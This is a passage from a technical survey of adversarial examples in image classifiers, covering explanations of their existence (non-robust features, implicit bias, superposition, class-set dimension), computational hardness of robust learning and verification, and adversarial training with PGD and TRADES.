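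This would also explain why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained on similar data should find similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed version. Those that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

### Are the patterns really in the data?

The online journal Distill published six comments on these experiments. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. A small change towards "cat" could make an image look slightly more like a cat, and when the labels are random, a network can learn from even a slight correlation. Goh trained a linear classifier on only the robust features of the random version and reached 23.5% accuracy on the original test set, so part of that result does come from robust features. The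 same method reached only 6.81% with the fixed version, which is below chance. The fixed version is therefore much stronger evidence. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had designed it with this problem in mind.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, relabelled the training images with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 images it had misclassified. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace argued that the labels leak information about the network that produced them, and that both experiments are a form of distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Engstrom and colleagues replied that imitation could succeed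 only if the first network had learned good features, which is what they had claimed it learned.

The strongest objection came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who built adversarial examples that contain no such features. Each step of the attack pushed one network towards the wrong class while pushing ten other networks towards the right one. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the resulting images fooled the targeted network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas images made with ordinary PGD fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with the new images. The network trained on them classified only 2.5% of the original test set correctly. It gave 75.9% of the test set the label that training had paired with the visible content, such as "deer" for cats. This also answers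 Wallace, because the training labels again matched the first network's predictions, but the new network did not learn to imitate it.

Nakkiran also trained a fragile network on data with no fragile patterns. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. A network trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples, wrong labels included, switched its answer on almost every test image under a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network.

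Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had not meant to claim that every adversarial example uses real features, only that many do and that removing the "bugs" would not eliminate those. They also maintained that networks trained on the fixed version prefer the non-robust patterns to the visible ones. Nakkiran's figures for ordinary PGD suggest that this preference is less general. Under an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, 33.2% of test images followed the perturbation's pattern and 27.3% followed the visible content, but under the ℓ∞ budget the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. Researchers still discuss both kinds of example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights.

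### Why gradient descent may choose a fragile solution

The existence of non-robust features does not explain why training relies on them when the same data would support a robust classifier. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that this can happen in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units,

N(x) = Σ vⱼ·max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

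trained with the logistic or exponential loss. They assume gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small.

Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the weights larger, so they grow without limit. Their direction settles, however. Earlier theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky show that, once the training loss is low enough, the direction converges to a stationary point of this problem:

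minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

where θ contains all the weights and biases. (A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be one.) Gradient descent thus favours networks that fit the data with small weights, a preference that researchers call its implicit bias. In a linear classifier without a bias term, the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest example, so the preference helps robustness. With a hidden layer it can do the reverse.

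The theorem concerns m training inputs of length √d in d dimensions, nearly perpendicular to each other, with a sizable fraction in each class. If they are exactly perpendicular, m can be at most about d/3. For example, there could be 1,024 perpendicular inputs in 3,072 dimensions, half in each class. One network that fits them has a separate hidden unit for each input, with a negative bias that keeps the unit at zero for all the others. Vardi and colleagues use this construction to prove that a robust network exists. In this example, a perturbation must have length nearly 14 to change the network's answer on a training input, while the input itself has length about 55.

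A second network fits the same data with only two hidden units. One unit's weights are the sum of all the positive inputs divided by d, and the other's are the same for the negative inputs. This network also outputs exactly +1 or −1 on every example. With the weights balanced between the layers, its ½‖θ‖² is about 0.8, compared with about 1,000 for the robust network. But each unit adds up the input's overlaps with 512 examples. If the adversary subtracts a small multiple of every positive example and adds the same multiple of every negative one, all the overlaps shift together, and a total change of length just over 1.73 reverses the answer on any positive input. The opposite change does the same for negative inputs.

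The two-unit network illustrates a theorem that covers every stationary point in networks of any width. The theorem shows that a perturbation along Σ yᵢxᵢ, with length at most a constant times √(d/m), reverses the network's answer on every training example. This direction depends only on the data, so it works against any network that gradient flow could produce from them. The result is consistent with how real adversarial examples transfer between networks.

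Nearly perpendicular data are unusual, though. If the inputs are random points on the sphere, the theorem covers only around √d/log d of them, far fewer than any real training set contains. In experiments, Vardi and colleagues found that the same perturbation also reversed the answer on almost all examples in much larger datasets. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed the limit on the size of the training set by assuming instead that the data form clusters whose centres are nearly perpendicular. They proved that gradient flow then reaches a network that has a low error rate on new examples but can be fooled by a perturbation much shorter than √d. Yet a network exists that only perturbations of order √d can fool.

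The conditions are still strict at realistic sizes. With d = 3,072 and ten clusters with exactly perpendicular centres, the standard deviation within a cluster must be below about 0.017, on a scale where a centre's coordinates are about 1 in size. Photographs of cats vary far more than that. The theorems prove that implicit bias can make a shallow network fragile on tightly clustered data, but they don't show how much of the fragility of image classifiers it causes. They are relevant to the choice of loss because the logistic loss that ordinary training minimises depends only on the scores at the training points. It can approach zero while the scores at points a short distance away have the wrong sign.

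### Storing more features than there is room for

Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often describe a hidden layer's activity as a weighted sum of directions, one for each learned feature. A layer with n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. But if few features are present in any one input, a network can store many more than n features by using directions that are only roughly perpendicular. This is called superposition, and it causes interference. When one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with that feature's direction appears slightly active too.

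Ordinary inputs cause little interference, and a network can learn negative biases that filter it out. But an adversary can slightly activate many features, chosen so that their interference with one target adds up. If a layer stored 100 features along random directions in 20 dimensions, two directions would typically overlap by about 0.22. A change of total length 1, spread over the other 99 features, could then change the target by about 2.2. Linear classifiers are fragile for the same reason, because many small contributions add up.

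Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, first tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. In these networks they could calculate superposition exactly, as the number of features represented per hidden dimension, and increase it by making each feature rarer in the data. They trained 30 networks on features present in 10% to 100% of inputs, then perturbed the inputs by 10% of their average length and measured the reconstruction error. Vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. In a second experiment, they used adversarial training to make the networks more robust, and superposition fell. In the example they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice the average interference of the robust one.

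Both experiments change one thing and observe another, so they are evidence of cause and effect, at least in toy networks that reconstruct inputs rather than classify them. The second experiment is cleaner, because making features rarer in the first changes the inputs as well as the superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that rarer features should, if anything, make a network more robust, because fewer units are active to pass the attack on. Adversarially trained networks were also often more robust than expected from their remaining superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

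The evidence from a real image classifier is weaker, because nobody can yet set or directly measure the amount of superposition in such a network. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders to the hidden layers of ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct each pattern of activity from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Reconstruction should be harder when there is more superposition. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks.

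Adversarial training therefore seems to make hidden activity easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition, but reduced superposition is still an inference. Another possible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network discard its non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues would expect. That would leave less to rebuild, however the remaining features were stored. A further result is purely correlational. In the last stage of the network, images altered by PGD activated 2.8 times as many dictionary entries as clean images, while images altered by a single gradient step activated hardly more than clean ones.

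### How large is the set of inputs that a network calls a cat?

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied which images, besides photographs, a network puts in each class. They defined a class's "perceptual manifold" as the set of all possible images to which the network assigns that class with probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they started with random noise and adjusted it by gradient ascent on the class's log-probability until the probability passed 0.9.

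They measured the dimension of the samples in two ways. The first is the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the samples' principal axes. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in others, the ratio is 10. The second method compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These two distances become more alike as the dimension rises. With a limited number of samples, this method gives only a lower bound on the dimension.

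The participation ratio was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528. CLIP, a network that matches images to text, had a ratio of over 135,000 even when the text was a string of random letters.

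Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. Most came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores networks against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, and the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250. It also varied between classes. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the samples for deer, dog and horse had participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140, and a person could recognise the animals in them. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and every sample looked like noise.

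They propose that the high dimension causes the fragility. If the set of "cat" images fills nearly all of image space, every picture of a dog must lie close to it. In a simplified model where the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in D dimensions, the squared distance from a random point to the set falls steadily as d rises. But even when d = D, the squared distance in their simulation is about 50, which is a distance of about 7. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it only 1.74. The model therefore reproduces the trend but doesn't explain why such small changes are enough to fool a network.

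The measurements are also less independent than the argument requires. Because a network's output is continuous, any image above the 0.9 threshold is surrounded by a small ball of images, in all 3,072 dimensions, that are also above it. Strictly, the set therefore has full dimension in every network, robust or not, and the participation ratio instead describes how widely the samples spread. Those samples began as random noise, which spreads equally in every direction. If a network is so fragile that a tiny change to noise produces a confident "cat", the search stops almost at once and the samples remain nearly pure noise, with a participation ratio near the maximum. A high ratio may therefore partly be another measure of fragility. As a check, Salvatore and colleagues also measured distances from photographs, which closely followed those from noise. This makes the measure relevant to real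 images but does not establish the direction of causation, and none of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension.

### What would separate these explanations?

Most of these explanations can be true together. In the clustered data that Frei and colleagues study, adding up the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label, gives a direction that predicts the labels of new examples. With many clusters, a comparatively small change along this direction reverses the prediction, so the direction is a useful, non-robust feature. Implicit bias could therefore explain why networks rely on such features, and superposition could result from storing so many of them. Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features cannot explain why the whole set of images classified as "cat" shrinks in robust networks. But a network that does not respond to faint patterns would need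 large, visible changes before it classified noise as a cat, and that alone could make the samples less varied.

The explanations differ on what would make a network robust. If superposition is the main cause of fragility, a network with enough capacity to represent every feature separately should be robust. If non-robust features are the main cause, that network should stay fragile as long as the data contain faint patterns that predict the label. The proof by Vardi and colleagues applies to networks of any width, so extra hidden units would not help on the data it covers.

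One could test this with two versions of an artificial dataset whose features are known, adding a predictive but non-robust feature to only one version. On each version, one would train some networks with fewer hidden dimensions than features and some with more, keeping the features equally rare throughout to avoid the confound in the first toy experiment of Gorton and Lewis. One would also have to measure superposition in every network, because a network may superpose features even when it has enough dimensions to represent them separately. The results would favour Ilyas and colleagues if fragility depended on the presence of the non-robust feature, and Gorton and Lewis if it varied with superposition. To isolate the effect of gradient descent, one could construct a robust network for the same data by hand and continue training it with the ordinary loss. If it became fragile, the training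 would be responsible, since the data and the architecture would not have changed.

Testing the claim about dimension requires a different intervention, penalising the spread of each class's samples during training without using adversarial examples. High dimension would look like a cause of fragility if the networks then withstood strong attacks on real photographs, and like a symptom if the sets shrank but the photographs remained as easy to attack as before.

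## Why not minimise adversarial error directly?

Three obstacles make it difficult to train a robust network by directly minimising its adversarial error on the training data. The zero-one loss has no useful gradient. Minimising it is computationally hard when some labels are noisy, even for linear classifiers with no adversary. With an adversary, evaluating the loss at just one input requires solving a maximisation problem, which is also hard for neural networks.

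### A loss without a slope

In the earlier number-line example, the inputs −2 and −0.5 are labelled −1, and 0.2 and 3 are labelled +1. With a budget of 0.3, the classifier f(x) = x + b has an adversarial risk of zero if b is above 0.1 and at most 0.2. Outside that interval, the risk is 1/4 down to b = −2.7 and up to b = 1.7. Gradient descent starting at b = 0 therefore has a gradient of zero and never changes b, although increasing b by slightly more than 0.1 would remove the only error. Trying many values of b would work here, but it is impractical for a network with millions of parameters.

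The adversary has the same problem when searching over inputs. The classifier f(x) = x has a zero-one loss of 0 at the input 0.2 and at all nearby points, so PGD applied to this loss would never leave its starting point. An attacker who relies on gradients therefore needs a surrogate too, such as the logistic loss, which rises steadily as the input moves towards the boundary at zero.

Replacing the step with a very steep sigmoid, whose gradient is never exactly zero, cannot make the problem much easier. A classifier that minimises a steep enough sigmoid loss also nearly minimises the zero-one loss on the training data.

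### Noisy labels and linear classifiers

A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Whether such an algorithm exists is the P versus NP question. Most computer scientists think none does, but nobody has proved it.

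A halfspace is a linear classifier with two classes. If some halfspace classifies every training example correctly, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. The problem is harder when no halfspace is perfect, for instance because some labels are wrong. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that, for inputs made of zeros and ones and any constant κ > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that labels a fraction 1/2 + κ of the examples correctly, even when some monomial labels a fraction 1 − κ of them correctly.

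A monomial is a rule such as "x₁ and x₂ are both 1". This rule is a halfspace, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 > 0, so the theorem concerns data that a halfspace can fit well. With κ = 0.01, some halfspace gets 99% of the examples right. But unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a halfspace that gets even 51% right, although always predicting the more common label gets at least 50%.

The theorem covers only algorithms that must output a halfspace. For algorithms that may output any classifier, *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) reports that no NP-hardness results were known, and that the evidence of hardness came from assumptions about cryptography or typical random problems. The theorem also concerns only the worst possible data. *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014) notes that efficient algorithms exist for noisy data from certain restricted classes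 of distributions.

Adding an adversary does not make the problem go away. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (2020) considers inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. Suppose an algorithm must output a halfspace whose adversarial risk is within a constant factor of the lowest that any halfspace achieves, plus a small allowance. No polynomial-time algorithm can always do this, whatever the constant, unless efficient randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. (Theorists write this last condition as NP ⊆ RP. Assuming that it is false is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP.)

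### The adversary's search

For a linear classifier, the adversary can choose each coordinate's change separately, so the worst-case margin has the closed form given earlier, y·f(x) − ε‖w‖₁. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019) used this in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* to show that when some linear classifier has zero adversarial risk, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn one whose adversarial risk is as low as desired. The difficulty of learning linear classifiers therefore comes mostly from noise rather than from the adversary.

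This changes when the score includes products of two inputs. Awasthi and colleagues studied classifiers that output the sign of a polynomial. A linear classifier has degree 1, and terms such as x₁x₂ make the degree 2. Suppose the adversary wants to maximise −x₁x₂ − x₂x₃ − x₁x₃ with each coordinate between −1 and 1. Each term is largest when its two coordinates have opposite signs, but three coordinates cannot all have opposite signs, so the maximum is 1 rather than 3. The best sign for one coordinate depends on the others. With thousands of coordinates, the adversary faces quadratic programming, a well-known NP-hard problem.

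Even if checking a classifier is hard, learning one might not be, since a learner might find a different classifier that is easy to check. To rule this out, Awasthi and colleagues constructed a set of roughly n² labelled points for n inputs that forces any correct degree-2 classifier to stay close to a chosen polynomial. They proved that, unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish data on which some degree-2 classifier has zero adversarial risk from data on which every degree-2 classifier has an adversarial risk above, say, 24%. The hardness comes from the adversary alone, because without one, noise-free data of this kind can be learned in polynomial time for any fixed degree.

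An approximate answer is still possible at degree 2. Awasthi and colleagues used semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, in an algorithm that either proves there is no adversarial example within the budget or finds one within a larger budget. The larger budget is the original multiplied by a constant and by √(ln n), where n is the number of inputs. For 3,072 inputs, √(ln n) is about 2.8.

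They also used a similar method to attack a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, which they had trained on MNIST to resist PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The new attack fooled the network on 297 of 300 images where PGD had succeeded, and on 244 of 800 images where PGD had failed. So PGD missed many adversarial examples even on a small network. The new attack took about 200 seconds for each problem it solved, which is far too slow to use in a training loop.

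### From logic puzzles to adversarial examples

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that, for ReLU networks, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input meets given linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) points out that searching for an adversarial example under an ℓ∞ budget of ε is a problem of this kind. The input constraints keep each coordinate within ε of its original value, and the output constraint requires a wrong class to score at least as high as the right one.

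The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Katz and colleagues turn the formula into a network, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

1. "Not x" becomes 1 − x.
2. A clause with parts q₁, q₂ and q₃ becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This is 1 if at least one part is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
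3. The network adds up the outputs of the m clauses. The total is m exactly when every clause holds.

But a network's inputs are real numbers, and setting every input to ½ gives every clause an output of 1, whether or not the formula has a solution. Katz and colleagues added a component to force inputs close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the published component allows every value between 0 and 1, including ½. They replaced it with

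b(x) = max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½,

which is zero at 0 and 1 and negative in between. Katz and colleagues repaired their own proof in a later version.

These parts can be combined into one score, which makes the link to adversarial examples exact. Assume that each clause uses three different variables, and let

F(x) = ½ + (the sum of the clause outputs − m) + (the sum of b(xᵢ) over all the variables).

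If the formula has a solution, F equals ½ at that solution. If it has none, F is at most −½ wherever the inputs all lie between 0 and 1. To prove this, we round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1. Some clause must fail at the rounded inputs, so before rounding, that clause's output was at most the total distance its three variables moved. The b terms subtract at least that distance, so F is at least 1 below ½.

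F is negative at the point whose coordinates are all ½, so the network predicts −1 there. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of ½ can reach every input whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The point therefore has an adversarial example exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast, exact test for adversarial examples would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT.

To be NP-complete, the problem must also have solutions that can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed checking the input itself, but did not show that it can always be written down briefly. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are active (have a positive input). Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming can solve the problem in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from the number of possible lists, which is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, for a network with 300 ReLUs. The problem remains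 NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an extended version of Sälzer and Lange's paper, proves hardness for networks that use only ReLU activations.

### When two budgets overlap

The maximisation also makes the loss at one input depend on the classifier's predictions at nearby inputs. Suppose two equally likely inputs lie on a line, A at 0 and B at 1. A has the label +1 with probability 0.6, and B has the label −1 with probability 0.9. Without an adversary, the best classifier predicts +1 at A and −1 at B, and its error rate is (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.25.

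With a budget of 0.6, the adversary can move A anywhere from −0.6 to 0.6 and B anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6. Both ranges include the points from 0.4 to 0.6. If a classifier predicts +1 throughout A's range, it also predicts +1 in part of B's range, where the adversary can use it against B. If a range contains both predictions, the adversary always wins there, whichever label is true. These are the main options:

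| Predictions in A's range | Predictions in B's range | Expected loss at A | Expected loss at B | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all +1 | all +1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| all +1 | mixed | 0.4 | 1 | 0.70 |
| mixed | all −1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| all −1 | all −1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The best classifier predicts −1 everywhere, including at A, where +1 is the more likely label. The best prediction at A depends on where B is and how certain B's label is, so we can't find it by looking at A alone. With a budget of 0.4, the ranges no longer meet, so the classifier can again treat each input separately and reach an error of 0.25.

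### What the hardness results assume

The results on noisy halfspaces, degree-2 classifiers and ReLU networks all assume P ≠ NP or the slightly stronger NP ≠ RP. Both assumptions are unproven but have not been refuted, so these results stand.

Some work on computational hardness also relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. The result is compatible with P ≠ NP, because such a running time can be far larger than any polynomial.

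The 2020 paper also gave a stronger version of one of the results above, and that version did assume ETH. It stated that learning halfspaces with noisy labels and an adversary takes time at least 2^((d/ξ)^c) for some constant c > 0, where d is the number of inputs and ξ is the allowance for extra error. ETH no longer supports this bound, but the bound could still be true. It would follow from the weaker assumption that 3-SAT takes time at least 2^(n^c) for some c > 0, and a 2^o(n) running time for 3-SAT does not by itself contradict that assumption.

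The refutation does not help anyone check a real network either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster of OpenAI's two algorithms is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### How far exact verification gets

Because NP-hardness describes the worst case, a trained network may be much easier to check than one built to encode a difficult formula. An exact verifier is a program that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none. Modern verifiers quickly compute bounds on each unit's output. These bounds often show that a ReLU must be active, or must be inactive, throughout the permitted region. The verifier then splits the problem into cases only for the ReLUs that remain undecided, and it can drop a case as soon as the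 bounds rule out an error there.

Katz and colleagues tested an early verifier on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. At one test point, the verifier took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in any input would alter the advice. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours.

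Verifiers have improved a great deal since. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of an annual contest run on standard hardware in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The table shows the best result on four of the contest's problem sets. A problem counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Average time limit per problem | Solved by the best tool |
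|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| 3-SAT formulas written as ReLU networks | 100 to 35,000 | 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| Residual networks for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify | not given | 360 s | 38 of 60 |

The formulas in the second row had at most 100 variables, so the perfect score there is weak evidence about larger ones. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 set removed the images that a basic method could prove safe, so verifiers would do better on a random sample. The last set is also harder than average, because its proposer chose many of the problems for their long running times. On the full test sets for the same six networks, a leading verifier left 2,994 of 60,000 checks (5%) unresolved after 1,000 seconds each. For the worst of the six, at a budget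 of 2/255, it left 14% unresolved.

Small networks can also be hard to verify. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, the overall winner of the contest resolved only 123 of 200 problems at a budget of 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported all 200 as robust. But the problem set contains almost no known adversarial examples, and its proposers warn that it may not expose a verifier that wrongly declares networks robust. Ladner and colleagues also recorded ten incorrect or unsupported answers from ACT elsewhere in the contest.

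Exact verification is therefore a realistic way to test some finished networks, but not to train them. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. At 100 seconds each, one machine would need 58 days for a single pass, and training normally takes many passes, with the weights changing throughout. Even an instant verifier would return only yes or no for each image. That result is the adversarial zero-one loss, which gives gradient descent no direction in which to change the weights.

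## What do adversarial training, TRADES and MART minimise instead?

Exact verification is too slow for training and gives no gradient, so practitioners replace the adversarial zero-one loss with a smooth loss and the exact search with PGD. Three such losses dominate work on robust image classifiers, and all of them use class probabilities. A network computes these with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each class score by the sum of the exponentials. Let p_k(x) be the probability of class k at input x, and p(x) the list of all class probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p_y(x), where y is the correct class. With two classes, it equals the logistic loss of the margin.

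### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues proposed choosing the network's weights θ to minimise the largest cross-entropy within the budget:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −ln p_y(x + δ) ].

This is the supremum-based surrogate with cross-entropy as the loss. If a network misclassifies a point, it assigns the correct class a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. Adversarial risk is therefore at most this objective divided by ln 2, and a network with an objective close to zero would withstand almost every attack within the budget. But the bound holds only for the true maximum, and PGD may find a smaller value.

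For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, one training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point within its budget.
2. Take seven PGD steps of size 2/255 to raise the cross-entropy.
3. Treat the results as ordinary training images with their original labels. Compute the gradient of their cross-entropy with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step against it.

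Each training step needs eight gradient computations instead of one. A cheaper attack in step 2 would save most of this cost, but Mądry and colleagues found that it could ruin the result. They trained the same wide residual network in three ways:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under a one-step attack | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
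| Altered by a one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered by seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on one-step attacks classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of perturbations that one-step attacks produce, which the network can overfit. PGD training lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points and raised robust accuracy by about 42 points.

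Network size also mattered. A network with layers a tenth as wide reached 79.4% clean and 43.7% robust accuracy after the same training. On MNIST, some very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although they could learn to classify the digits when trained on clean images. A robust decision boundary has to avoid a whole cube around each image instead of a single point, so it may need a more complicated shape. A larger MNIST network reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, with a budget of 0.3.

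### Why training can use the gradient at the perturbed image

Step 3 holds the perturbation fixed while it computes the gradient, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss with weights θ and perturbation δ, and let Φ(θ) be its maximum over δ. Suppose δ ranges over a closed and bounded set, and the gradient of g with respect to θ exists and is continuous in both variables. Then the slope of Φ in a direction h is the largest value of h·∇g(θ, δ*) over all maximisers δ*. If there is only one maximiser, the gradient of Φ is the gradient of g at that maximiser.

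For example, let g = 2θδ − δ², with both variables between −1 and 1. The best δ equals θ, so the maximum is θ² and its slope is 2θ. If we hold δ fixed and differentiate g with respect to θ, we get 2δ, which also equals 2θ at the best δ. We can ignore how the best δ changes with θ because g is flat in δ at its peak.

Neural networks don't meet these conditions. ReLUs put kinks in the loss, so its gradient is not continuous. Mądry and colleagues expected this to be harmless because the kinks occupy a negligible part of the space. PGD also finds local maxima, not the global maximum. Mądry and colleagues therefore applied the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point, so the step at least improves the network against an adversary confined to that region. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can be misleading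 when the search falls well short of the global maximum. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that training converges with approximate maximisers, under further assumptions and if a measure of the search's quality stays good enough.

The remaining difficulty is that several perturbations may be equally bad. For this case, Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that a step against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* that the corollary is false. Mądry and colleagues had proved that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, and concluded that the opposite step must lower it. That inference holds for a smooth function but need not hold at a kink. Cevher, in *Challenges in Robust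 Machine Learning*, gives the example of maximising θδ over δ between −1 and 1, which yields |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser, and the gradient with respect to θ at δ = 1 is 1, but a step in either direction raises |θ|.

In that example θ is already at the best value. With two weights, a step can raise the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. Suppose two perturbations of an image have equal losses, with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A step of −s·(2, 1) lowers the first loss by 5s but raises the second by s, so the worst-case loss rises however small s is. Reducing only the second weight would lower both losses.

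Minimising a maximum tends to produce exact ties, because training keeps lowering whichever peak is highest. Near-ties can cause the same trouble with steps of ordinary size. Cevher's measurements show such near-ties, as did the earlier PGD restarts by Mądry and colleagues.

Latorre and colleagues proposed computing several adversarial examples for each image and combining their gradients. In the example above, one third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second is (0, 1), and a step in the opposite direction lowers both losses. On CIFAR-10, networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a standard way of rescaling a layer's outputs) gained robustness faster early in training with this method than with PGD training. With ReLUs and batch normalisation, which most image classifiers use, PGD training did better, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory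 cannot explain why. The standard gradient step therefore has good experimental support, but the theorem usually cited for it does not prove that it works.

### TRADES: separating ordinary errors from fragile answers

Adversarial training uses no clean images, so it has no direct way to trade clean accuracy against robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a loss that does, which they called TRADES. They began with an identity for two classes:

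adversarial risk = ordinary error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but some perturbation within the budget changes its answer. The identity holds because an adversary succeeds on every input the classifier already gets wrong, and on a correctly classified input only if the decision boundary is within the budget.

Reducing the ordinary error can increase the boundary error. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between −1 and +1 in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no ordinary error, but every input is within ε of the other label, so its adversarial risk is 1. A classifier that always outputs +1 has an ordinary error of 1/2 and no boundary error, so its adversarial risk is 1/2.

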